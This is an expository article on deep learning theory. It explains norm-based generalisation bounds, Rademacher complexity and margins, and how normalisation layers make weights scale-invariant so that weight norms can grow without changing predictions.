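# Why normalisation can improve generalisation without controlling the global norm

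## Normalisation layers, weight norms and the question between them

A neural network passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each possible label. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of labelled examples.

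Most modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activations (the numbers passed between layers) using their own mean and spread. The technique caught on after *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) showed that it could train an image classifier to the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. Speed was the main aim, but networks with normalisation layers also tend to make fewer mistakes on new data, and researchers still disagree about why. According to one long-standing theory, networks perform well on new data because their weights are small, but normalisation doesn't limit the size of the weights.

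### Training error, test error and the gap between them

The training error is the share of training examples that a network labels wrongly, and the test error is the same share on fresh examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, so a network with no training mistakes and a test error of 14% has a gap of 14 percentage points. People often say that a network "generalises better" when they only mean that its test error is lower. A lower test error can also come from a better fit to the training data, with the gap unchanged or even wider.

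There is no obvious reason for the generalisation gap to be small. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with about 1.65 million weights still learned every label. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing, while the same architecture trained on the true labels reached 85.75%.

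The architecture, the number of weights and the training procedure were identical in the two runs, so none of them can explain on its own why the second network did well. The difference must show up in the particular weights that training reached when the labels contained a real pattern. A decade later, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, still call this a central puzzle of the field, and one of their experiments illustrates it. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they became increasingly confident while disagreeing with one another. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set. A perfect fit to the training data therefore does not determine how a network behaves on other data.

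Theorists have looked for a capacity measure that distinguishes the two networks. Such a measure is a number that expresses how rich a set of functions a trained network belongs to, and so how far it could overfit. The number of weights doesn't distinguish the two because it is the same for both. The size of the weights can differ, which is the main reason for considering norms as capacity measures.

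### Norms, Lipschitz constant and margin on a small network

A norm is a measure of size, and there are several for a network. A very small one without normalisation is enough to tell them apart. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

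For positive inputs, the first output is twice the first input and the second output is three times the second input. The input (3, 1) gives hidden activations of 6 and 1 and outputs of 6 and 3.

The **spectral norm** of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The matrix W₁ doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, so its spectral norm is 2. W₂ has spectral norm 3 by the same reasoning. The **Frobenius norm** is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √5 ≈ 2.24 for W₁ and √10 ≈ 3.16 for W₂. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, because it includes the stretching in every direction, not only the strongest.

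The **path norm** treats the network as a whole. It multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input through a hidden unit to an output, then adds the products. Of the eight routes here, six pass through a zero weight and the other two contribute 2 × 1 and 1 × 3, so the path norm is 5. A second version squares each product before adding and takes the square root of the sum, which gives √13 ≈ 3.61. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues examine both versions in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017).

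The **Lipschitz constant** is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so it depends on the weights only through the function they compute. In the example, the global constant, taken over all inputs, is 3, and a small change in a positive second input achieves this ratio. Near the input (3, −1), the second hidden unit is off, so only the first input affects the output and the local constant is 2.

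Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives 2 × 3 = 6, an upper limit on the global Lipschitz constant, because no layer can stretch a vector by more than its spectral norm and ReLU does not stretch vectors. The limit is twice the true value here because the direction W₁ stretches most is one W₂ leaves unchanged. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) uses "Lipschitz constant" for the product itself, but in a network with many layers the gap between the product and the true constant can be much larger than in this example.

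The last quantity is the **margin**, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. If the input (3, 1) belongs to the first class, its margin is 6 − 3 = 3. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

Norms are hard to interpret without the margin. Doubling every weight in the example makes the outputs, the Lipschitz constant and the product of spectral norms four times as large, but the network still assigns every input to the same class. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that weights can grow without changing the classifications in ordinary training too. Once a network labels all the training examples correctly, the usual classification loss can still fall, and it approaches zero only as the outputs, and with them the weights, grow towards infinity. The raw norm then mostly reflects how long the network was trained. Dividing the norm by the margin removes this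 effect, at least in the example, where the ratio is 6/3 = 2 before the doubling and 24/12 = 2 after it.

### Two meanings of "global norm"

The phrase "global norm" can refer to two different quantities. One is the Euclidean length of all the weights taken as a single vector, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example this is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 9) ≈ 3.87. Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all the weights slightly at each training step, acts on this number. Zhang and colleagues describe weight decay as equivalent to confining the weights to a ball around zero.

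The other is the product of the layers' norms, which is 6 with spectral norms and about 7.07 with Frobenius norms. Such products appear in norm-based bounds, which are upper limits on the generalisation gap computed from the norms of the weight matrices, the margin and the number of training examples. The next section derives one of these bounds.

The table shows that the weight norms can change without changing the function. In its middle column, W₁ is ten times larger and W₂ ten times smaller, but the function is exactly the same because scaling ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor.

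| Quantity | Original network | W₁ × 10, W₂ ÷ 10 | All weights × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Euclidean length | 3.87 | 22.36 | 7.75 |
| Product of spectral norms | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 7.07 | 7.07 | 28.28 |
| Path norm | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Global Lipschitz constant | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Margin at (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The length is nearly six times larger in the middle column, and the other values are unchanged. Depth can also make the overall length and the product of the layer norms very different. Twenty layers with a Frobenius norm of 2 each have an overall length of about 8.9, but the product of their norms is just over a million.

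Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 and found that the product of spectral norms closely followed the generalisation gap during training, while the global norm did not. They had removed batch normalisation and weight decay, so the result does not carry over directly to normalised networks.

### What normalisation layers compute

The common types of normalisation layer share one recipe, which Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, write out in a single form. For each activation $x_i$, the layer takes a set $S_i$ of $m$ related activations, finds their mean and spread, and uses them to shift and rescale $x_i$:

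$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_i} x_k, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S_i}(x_k-\mu_i)^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \beta.$$

The smoothing constant ε, 0.00001 in Wu and He's code, prevents division by zero when the activations hardly vary. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β along with its weights. Ioffe and Szegedy included them so that the network could undo the normalisation where that helps. If γ equals the original spread and β the original mean, the layer returns its input unchanged.

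The types differ in the set $S_i$. In an image network, a layer's activations come in channels, and each channel is the response of one learned filter across the whole image.

- **Batch normalisation** takes one channel at a time and pools it over all the images in the current training batch.
- **Layer normalisation**, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed for networks that process sequences, pools all the channels of a single example.
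- **Group normalisation** splits the channels of a single example into groups, 32 by default, and pools within each group. With one group it is the same as layer normalisation.

Unlike layer and group normalisation, batch normalisation produces an output for each image that depends on the other images in the batch. To avoid this dependence at test time, the layer uses fixed averages collected from the training data, which makes it a fixed linear rescaling. Layer and group normalisation do the same computation in training and testing.

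Zhang and Sennrich (2019) simplified layer normalisation further in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. Their version, RMSNorm, divides the activations by their root mean square without first subtracting the mean. For the small network's hidden activations, 6 and 1, it divides by √(37/2) ≈ 4.30 and returns 1.39 and 0.23. If W₁ were ten times larger, the activations would be 60 and 10 and the divisor would be 43.0, so RMSNorm would return the same values.

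Large language models mostly use layer normalisation or RMSNorm, and so do many recent vision models, as Than (2025) notes in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*. Batch normalisation is the usual choice in convolutional image networks because it gives lower error when batches are large enough. When Wu and He trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, its error on held-out images was 23.6% with batch normalisation, 24.1% with group normalisation and 25.3% with layer normalisation. With only two images per processor, the error rose to 34.7% with batch normalisation but stayed at 24.1% with group normalisation.

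### The question

Normalised networks often generalise moderately better. In the cleanest comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with and without its batch normalisation layers, using no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. Test accuracy was 85.75% with the layers and 82.00% without them. Both versions had zero training error, so the 3.75-point difference is entirely in the generalisation gap.

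Other results point the same way but are harder to interpret. When Zhang and Sennrich added layer normalisation to an English–German translation model, its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 21.7 to 22.6 on one test set but by only 0.2 on another. Neither figure shows whether the gap between training and test performance shrank or the model fit its training data better. Ioffe and Szegedy's ImageNet classifier went from 72.2% to 72.7% on held-out pictures when they added batch normalisation and changed nothing else. It reached 74.8% when they also raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) thirtyfold and adjusted several other settings. One of those adjustments was to cut the penalty on large weights to a fifth of its former strength. They found that this improved held-out accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the view that small weights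 explain the gain.

Small weights are the textbook explanation for good generalisation, but the RMSNorm example shows that normalisation does not help by keeping the weights small. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) traces the idea of favouring small weights from penalties on their squared length in the early 1990s to the weight decay of today's large models, and describes it as having beaten the rival approach of using fewer parameters. A layer that divides by the size of its input cancels any common factor in the weights before it, as Ioffe and Szegedy observed of batch normalisation, so training for accurate predictions does not penalise large weights. Multiplying the weights in front of every normalisation layer by a thousand makes both kinds of global norm enormous but barely changes the test error, and the tiny change comes only from the smoothing constant.

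Defenders of norm-based explanations, including Bartlett and colleagues and most recently Than, hold that size governs generalisation when measured properly. Than argues that normalisation layers shrink the relevant quantity, the Lipschitz constant, exponentially in the number of such layers. Critics, including Zhang and colleagues, reply that weight norms explain at most a small part of why networks generalise, with or without normalisation. The forum essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory* makes the same argument.

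## How a limit on weight norms becomes a limit on test error

If a classifier is fixed before anyone sees the data, its training error is a good estimate of its test error, because it is an average of n independent right-or-wrong outcomes. Such an average is typically within 1/√n of its expected value, or about half a percentage point for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained network, because its weights were chosen to fit those same images.

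The usual solution to this is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once, including whichever one training picks. This guarantee can hold only if the class is not too rich. The class of all networks with a given architecture is usually too rich, since those networks can fit random labels. Norm-based bounds therefore apply to a smaller class, the networks whose weight matrices have limited norms, and depend on how rich that class is.

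### Fitting random signs

The standard measure of richness is **Rademacher complexity**. The University of Washington's *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning* lecture slides introduce it with a question: how well can a class of classifiers fit random noise? Take the training inputs x₁ to xₙ and flip a coin for each, writing εᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The complexity of a class F of functions with a single numerical output is

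$$R(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\,\sup_{f \in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i f(x_i)\right].$$

The sum is large when the outputs of f agree in sign with the coin flips. The supremum (sup) selects the function that agrees best with each set of flips, and the expectation averages over all possible flips. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because its agreements and disagreements cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training inputs has complexity 1.

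Linear functions show how a norm limits the complexity. Let f(x) = w·x, where w has length at most M and every input has length at most B. The best w points in the same direction as the sum of the εᵢxᵢ, so the complexity is M/n times the average length of that sum. Because the signs εᵢ are random, the inputs partly cancel. The cross terms in the squared length average to zero, so the squared length averages at most nB², and the average length is at most B√n rather than Bn. The complexity is therefore at most MB/√n, however many coordinates the inputs have. The bounds for deep networks are all attempts to extend this result to many layers.

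To get from coin flips to the generalisation gap, imagine a second sample of the same size that stands in for fresh data. The gap is then roughly the difference between the average losses on the two samples, which is a sum of n paired differences. Both samples come from the same source, so swapping the two members of a pair makes no statistical difference, and a coin flip can decide each swap. This puts a random sign in front of every paired difference. Each sample can then contribute at most one Rademacher complexity, which explains the factor of 2 in the resulting theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

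$$\text{test loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + 2R + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where R is the complexity of the losses, and each loss lies between 0 and 1. The last term covers the risk of an unlucky sample. With 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, it adds about 2.2 percentage points. Everything else depends on R.

### Why the margin has to enter

R depends on the scale of the outputs, but the error rate depends only on which output is largest. Doubling the last layer of a ReLU network, or dividing it by a million, changes its norm without changing any classification, just as doubling every weight did in the previous section. A class of networks with a norm limit, however small the limit, therefore contains a scaled-down copy of every network, including the ones that memorised random labels, so the limit doesn't restrict classification at all without a margin.

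Bartlett and colleagues solve this by replacing the count of errors with the ramp loss, which is sensitive to scale. For a chosen threshold γ (here a margin, not the scale that a normalisation layer learns), the loss is 0 if the margin is at least γ, 1 if the answer is wrong, and falls in a straight line in between. In the small network of the previous section, the input (3, 1) had a margin of 3, so its loss is 0 for γ = 3 and one half for γ = 6. The ramp loss is never smaller than the error count, so a limit on it also limits the test error. Its slope is at most 1/γ in size, so the complexity of the losses is at most a constant times the complexity of the scores divided by γ. Shrinking the last layer no longer helps, because the margins shrink with it.

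*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin is also uninformative without a norm, so only the ratio of norm to margin is meaningful. If a bound had γ in its denominator and no norms in its numerator, you could take a network that classifies its training set correctly and multiply its weights by a large number. This would push the bound towards zero without changing any prediction on new data.

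The ratio also matters in practice. Bartlett and colleagues compared the margins of AlexNet when trained on true CIFAR-10 labels and when trained on random labels. The raw margins looked much alike. After they divided the margins by a norm-based quantity, those for random labels were clearly smaller.

### Peeling off the layers

Consider a ReLU network with d layers and one output, $f(x) = W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1 x)))$, where σ is ReLU and the Frobenius norm of layer j is at most $M_j$. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded its complexity by removing one layer at a time:

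1. The last layer is a single row of weights, so it behaves like the linear function above. Its best match with the coin flips is $M_d$ times the length of the vector $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(h(x_i))$, where h(x) holds the inputs to the last hidden layer's ReLUs. The factor $M_d$ moves out in front.
2. The vector has one entry for each hidden unit. Given a fixed Frobenius norm for the layer below, the vector is longest when one unit has all the weight and the others have none. One unit is therefore enough to describe the worst case, and the width drops out.
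3. ReLU never stretches differences between its inputs, so a standard result called the contraction principle lets the proof drop it. This costs a factor of 2. The unit's match with the flips may be strongly positive or strongly negative, ReLU acts differently on the two, and the proof adds both cases together.
4. What remains is the match between the coin flips and a network with d − 1 layers. The steps repeat until only the first layer is left. It is linear and contributes B/√n.

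Each round brings out one norm and one factor of 2. Written for a classifier with margin threshold γ, the result is

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error at margin } \gamma \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{B\;2^d \prod_{j=1}^{d}\|W_j\|_F}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where the training error at margin γ is the share of training examples whose margin is below γ, and O(·) hides constant factors and the small term for unlucky samples.

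The derivation assumes a limit $M_j$ fixed in advance, but ordinary training sets no such limit, and the formula uses the norms of the trained network. To justify this, the proofs apply the theorem to a series of limits, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, …, and give each a share of the failure probability δ. The trained network falls under one of these limits, and covering them all loosens the bound only logarithmically.

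The factor 2ᵈ makes the bound useless for deep networks even when every norm is 1. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that the factor disappears for a related norm if the activation function is antisymmetric, which ReLU is not. They also gave an example with three data points in which adding one ReLU layer raises the complexity from 12/16 to 13/16, so an induction that compares each layer's complexity with the next layer's can't avoid the growth.

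Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, got round this by peeling a different quantity. Write M for the product of the $M_j$, and Z for M times the length of the sum of the εᵢxᵢ, which is what remains after every layer has come off. Direct peeling gives nR ≤ 2ᵈ E[Z]. They instead placed the match inside an exponential with a free parameter λ > 0, and took the logarithm at the end:

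$$nR \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\!\left(2^d\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z}\right) \;=\; \frac{d\log 2}{\lambda} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z} \;\le\; \frac{d\log 2}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda M^2 B^2 n}{2} + MB\sqrt{n}.$$

The factors of 2 now accumulate inside the logarithm, where d of them add up to d log 2 instead of multiplying to 2ᵈ. The final step works because flipping any one coin barely changes Z, so Z stays close to its average. A larger λ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and the best compromise gives

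$$R \;\le\; \frac{B\left(\sqrt{2d\log 2}+1\right)\prod_{j=1}^{d} M_j}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For ten layers the depth factor is about 4.7, where direct peeling gives 1,024.

Golowich and colleagues also removed the remaining factor of √d under the extra condition that the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms. Frobenius norms measure the stretching in every direction, so if the two products stay close over many layers, at least one layer must stretch almost entirely in a single direction and pass on little more than one number. Everything after that layer is a function of one variable, and such functions form a small class. However, this version of the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of n. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, later removed √d except when the two norms nearly coincide in almost all of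 the early layers, but his bound still contains the product of norms.

### Bounds built on spectral norms

A layer's Frobenius norm can be far larger than its spectral norm, which is the most the layer can stretch a vector. For example, the identity matrix on 100 units leaves every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is 10. Two bounds from 2017 multiply spectral norms instead, which should give much smaller products.

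The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, for ReLU networks, is

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error at margin } \gamma + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_2\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\|W_i-A_i\|_{\text{rows}}}{\|W_i\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm, and ‖W‖ with the subscript "rows" is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows, each of which holds one unit's incoming weights. The tilde over the O means that the formula also omits logarithmic factors, including one in the width. The reference matrices $A_i$ must not depend on the training data, and the simple choice is zero. For residual networks, whose layers add a small change to their input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity, so that the sum measures how far each layer is from leaving its input unchanged. The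 choice of reference affects only the sum, and the product still contains the full spectral norms.

For the small network in the previous section, with zero references, the product is 6 and the factor in large brackets, including its power of 3/2, is about 4.0. Multiplying them gives about 24.

Their proof counts functions instead of peeling layers. It approximates each layer's possible outputs with a finite set, then tracks the errors through the network. Each later layer can multiply an error by up to its spectral norm, which gives the product in the bound. The numbers of approximations needed at each layer also multiply, so taking the logarithm of the total gives the sum.

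The second bound, from *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017), uses PAC-Bayes theory, which compares two probability distributions over weights. One is the "prior", fixed before seeing the data, and the other is the trained weights plus random noise. The gap is small if the two distributions are close. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s and a prior centred at zero, the distance between them is |w|²/(2s²), where |w| is the Euclidean length of all the weights together. More noise therefore gives a better bound, but too much would spoil the predictions. The proof requires that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every output by less than γ/4 on every input.

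How much noise a network can take depends on its spectral norms, because later layers stretch any disturbance in an earlier one. Suppose the noise in layer i has a spectral norm equal to a fraction $r_i$ of the layer's own, and no fraction is larger than 1/d. The output then changes by at most

$$e\,B\,P\,(r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_d),$$

where P is the product of the layers' spectral norms and e ≈ 2.72. Choosing the largest noise this permits gives the theorem

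$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error at margin } \gamma + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2 d^2 h\ln(dh)\prod_{i}\|W_i\|_2^2\,\sum_{i}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2} + \ln\frac{dn}{\delta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right),$$

where h is the width, the number of units per layer. The overall Euclidean length, the quantity weight decay acts on, does enter this proof, but only after a step that rescales the layers to equal spectral norms. In the final formula it survives as the sum of ratios.

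Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised bound of Bartlett and colleagues is always at least as good as theirs. They offer a simpler proof, which others have kept building on. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) restates Neyshabur's bound and equates the product of squared spectral norms with the network's global Lipschitz constant, though the product gives only an upper limit.

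| Bound | Norm multiplied across layers | Further growth with depth | Further growth with width | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2015 | Frobenius | 2ᵈ | none | peeling |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius | √d | none | peeling inside an exponential |
| Bartlett and colleagues | spectral | at least d^1.5 | through the row lengths | covering |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2017 | spectral | at least d^1.5 | at least √h | noise in the weights |

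Which bound is smallest depends on the shape of the weight matrices. In a network with ten layers of 100 units, where every matrix is the identity, the Frobenius norms multiply to ten billion. The spectral norms multiply to 1, and the remaining factors in both 2017 spectral bounds come to about 3,160, ignoring logarithms. In a network with ten layers of one unit each, all the norms coincide, and the extra factor is about 3 in the bound of Golowich and colleagues and about 32 in the spectral bounds.

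Limiting the sum of a matrix's row lengths can be much stricter than limiting its Frobenius norm. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the gap between the two can become arbitrarily large as the matrix grows. For the 100 × 100 identity matrix, the sum is 100 and the Frobenius norm is 10.

In the identity example, the classical bound based on the number of weights is tighter than any of the norm-based bounds. It has a factor of roughly dh, which is 1,000 here. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, their 2017 bound can be tighter than the classical one only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/d) times its spectral norm. That requires a matrix that stretches some directions much more than others, which matrices of unstructured random weights don't do.

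### Five layers and ten

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, each input has length 1, every example has a margin of 1, and every layer has a norm of 2, measured in whichever norm the bound multiplies. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the product of the norms divided by √50,000 is 32/224 ≈ 0.14 for five layers and 1,024/224 ≈ 4.6 for ten.

| Quantity | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
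| Product of norms / √n | 0.14 | 4.6 |
| With the factor √d | 0.32 | 14 |
| With the factor d^1.5 | 1.6 | 145 |
| With the factor 2ᵈ | 4.6 | 4,690 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so any entry above 1 is vacuous. With five layers, the top two rows would still give some information. With ten layers, no row does, and bringing the top row back to 0.14 would take about 51 million examples. Each further layer of norm 2 quadruples the number of examples needed. The result is very sensitive to the norm chosen. With a norm of 1.5 per layer instead of 2, the top entry for ten layers is 0.26.

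A Frobenius norm of 2 is not large, and Golowich and colleagues call their own assumption of a bounded product "quite restrictive in practice". According to a later University of Washington lecture, the bounds are rarely below 1 on real networks.

Even if the product of spectral norms stays constant, the spectral bounds still grow with depth through the factor d^1.5. This factor alone exceeds √n once d passes the cube root of n, which is about 37 layers for 50,000 examples.

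### Why the product can't go away

Golowich and colleagues replaced 2ᵈ with √d, but a proof that uses only the network's weight norms cannot also remove the product of those norms.

The simplest demonstration uses a network with one unit per layer. Let every training input be the same positive number B, and let layer j have any weight of size up to $M_j$. If every weight has its largest size, the network outputs plus or minus B times the product of the $M_j$, depending on the sign of the last weight. The sum of n random ±1 coin flips has an average size of about 0.8√n, so the network's best average match with the flips is about 0.8 times B times the product, divided by √n. With ten layers of norm 2 and 50,000 examples, that is about 3.7B, and no valid upper limit on the complexity of this class can be lower.

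Bartlett and colleagues proved a similar result for arbitrary training inputs and ordinary ReLU networks. Their construction uses the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The first layer computes a linear function and its negative, the middle layers pass both along unchanged, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. A deep ReLU network can therefore compute any linear function whose weight vector is no longer than half the product of the layers' spectral norms, so the class of such networks is at least as complex as that class of linear functions.

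Golowich and colleagues showed that if only the spectral norm of each layer is controlled, the complexity can also grow with the square root of the width. Their construction needs an activation function that takes the maximum over several units, so it does not apply directly to plain ReLU networks of more than one layer. Their lower bound for Frobenius norms has no width factor, and it depends on the norms in the same way as the upper bound.

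These results concern the complexity of the scores, which can be large even when there is little danger of overfitting. The one-unit network can produce only two classifiers, so it has almost no capacity to memorise, but its complexity is large because its outputs are large. A theorem in the 2015 paper by Neyshabur and colleagues addresses memorisation directly. They built networks with one hidden unit for each data point, each meant to respond only to its own point, so that the output weights can reproduce any labelling with a margin of 1. From this they concluded that the number of examples needed must grow at least as fast as the square root of the product of norms, up to logarithms. Their upper bound grows as the square of that product. Both are exponential in depth, but for twenty layers of norm 2 the square root is roughly a thousand and the square is roughly a trillion.

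The same paper bears most directly on weight decay. If only the overall Euclidean length μ of the weights is limited, the product of the Frobenius norms can be as large as (μ/√d)ᵈ. This happens when all layers have equal norms, like the twenty layers of norm 2 in the previous section. Limiting the length therefore can't prevent exponential growth with depth either.

These lower bounds apply to classes of networks. A particular trained network may have other properties, such as outputs that change little near the training data, that would justify a tighter bound but can't be determined from the norms alone.

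### The networks the proofs cover

All four bounds assume that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source, that the inputs have limited length, and that the network is a plain chain of weight matrices with fixed activation functions in between. The 2017 theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues covers only fully connected ReLU networks. The peeling proof of Golowich and colleagues for Frobenius norms needs an activation function that acts on each unit separately and whose output scales by the same factor when its input is multiplied by a positive number. Bartlett and colleagues allow a wider range of activation functions, including max-pooling (taking the largest value in a small patch of an image), as long as each has a finite Lipschitz constant and maps zero to zero.

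None of the four proofs covers networks with normalisation layers. Batch normalisation doesn't fit the setting during training, because its output for one input depends on the rest of the batch. Layer normalisation and RMSNorm handle each input separately, but multiplying the input by ten leaves their output practically unchanged, so they fail the scaling condition used in the peeling proof and in the rescaling step of the PAC-Bayes proof.

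With a smoothing constant of 0.00001, RMSNorm maps zero to zero and has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues could treat it as another activation function. However, the Lipschitz constant is 1/√0.00001 ≈ 316, reached for activations close to zero, so ten such layers would multiply the bound by 10²⁵. Multiplying the weights in front of an RMSNorm layer by ten would also raise the bound tenfold, even though the scores and margins would stay practically the same.

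## Why the weight norm can grow without changing the predictions

The bounds in the previous section grow with the weights. In a network with normalisation layers, most weight vectors can become longer or shorter without affecting the predictions, and ordinary gradient steps make them longer.

A normalisation layer cancels any positive common factor in the weights before it. Take a single unit with weights w and batch normalisation. Multiplying w by a positive number c multiplies the unit's activations, their mean and their spread by c, so c drops out when the layer subtracts the mean and divides by the spread. A negative c would flip the signs of the normalised activations. The loss L therefore satisfies L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0, and researchers call such weights scale-invariant.

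Batch normalisation normalises each unit separately, so each unit's weights can grow by their own factor without changing the output. Layer normalisation pools all the units of a layer, so its output stays the same only if the whole weight matrix grows by one common factor, as van Laarhoven (2017) points out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. The same is true of RMSNorm. In the small network of the first section, making only the first hidden unit's weights ten times larger would change the activations from 6 and 1 to 60 and 1. RMSNorm would then return 1.41 and 0.02 instead of 1.39 and 0.23.

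### Where the invariance fails

The smoothing constant ε breaks the invariance slightly because it does not scale with the weights. With ε = 0.00001 and an activation variance of 1, the effect is negligible. If the weights were a thousand times smaller, the variance would be 0.000001, a tenth of ε, and the normalised activations would shrink to about 30% of their former size. Growing the weights makes ε matter less, so ε limits only how far the weights can shrink without changing the predictions.

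The learned scale γ and shift β are applied after the division, so their own layer does not cancel changes in their size, but the next normalisation layer often does. If γ and β both grow by the same positive factor, that factor passes through ReLU and the next weight matrix, and the next normalisation layer divides it out. Van Laarhoven reports that weight decay on γ and β did not affect the results in preliminary experiments. By his account, it only really restrains the scales of the last normalisation layer.

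The last weight matrix is the main exception. No normalisation follows it, so doubling it doubles every score and every margin. In *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, Li and Arora (2019) freeze this layer at its random starting values to make the network fully scale-invariant. They rely on a finding by Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) that freezing it does not harm performance.

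In some architectures, the weights must be rescaled together to keep the predictions unchanged. In a pre-activation residual network, normalisation comes before the weights in each block, and the block adds its output to a running total. Enlarging the last weights of one block increases that block's share of the total, which changes the function. Enlarging all the network's weights by the same factor c can still leave the predictions unchanged. Li and Arora check this by tracking the power of c in the activations through the network. Each weight matrix raises the power by one, a normalisation layer without learned scale and shift resets it to zero, and an addition is allowed only if both inputs have the same power. The network is scale-invariant if the power at the output is zero.

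At test time, batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, so multiplying the weights of a finished network by ten changes the predictions unless these averages are rescaled too.

### Gradient steps make the weights longer

Moving w directly away from the origin does not change the loss, so the slope of the loss in that direction is zero. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives the same result as a formula:

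$$\nabla L(w)\cdot w = 0.$$

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves along the gradient, so it forms a right angle with w, and by Pythagoras

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\,\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2 .$$

Every step with a nonzero gradient makes the weights longer, even if it also improves the fit. With a gradient of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, weights of length 1 grow to √1.01 ≈ 1.005. The increases never cancel, so the squared length after many steps is the starting squared length plus the sum of the squared step lengths. Li and Arora extend the result to momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. The length still never falls if training starts with zero momentum and uses no weight decay.

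The weight norm grows only because training takes steps of finite size. Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps along roughly the same path would halve the growth in the squared norm, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the norm would not grow at all. The growth therefore reflects how training moved through weight space and does not measure how complicated the resulting function is.

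### Longer weights learn more slowly

The length does affect training, through the gradient. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w gives

$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w),$$

so doubling the weights halves the gradient. Geometrically, turning a vector of twice the length by the same angle means moving its tip twice as far, so the loss changes half as much per unit of distance.

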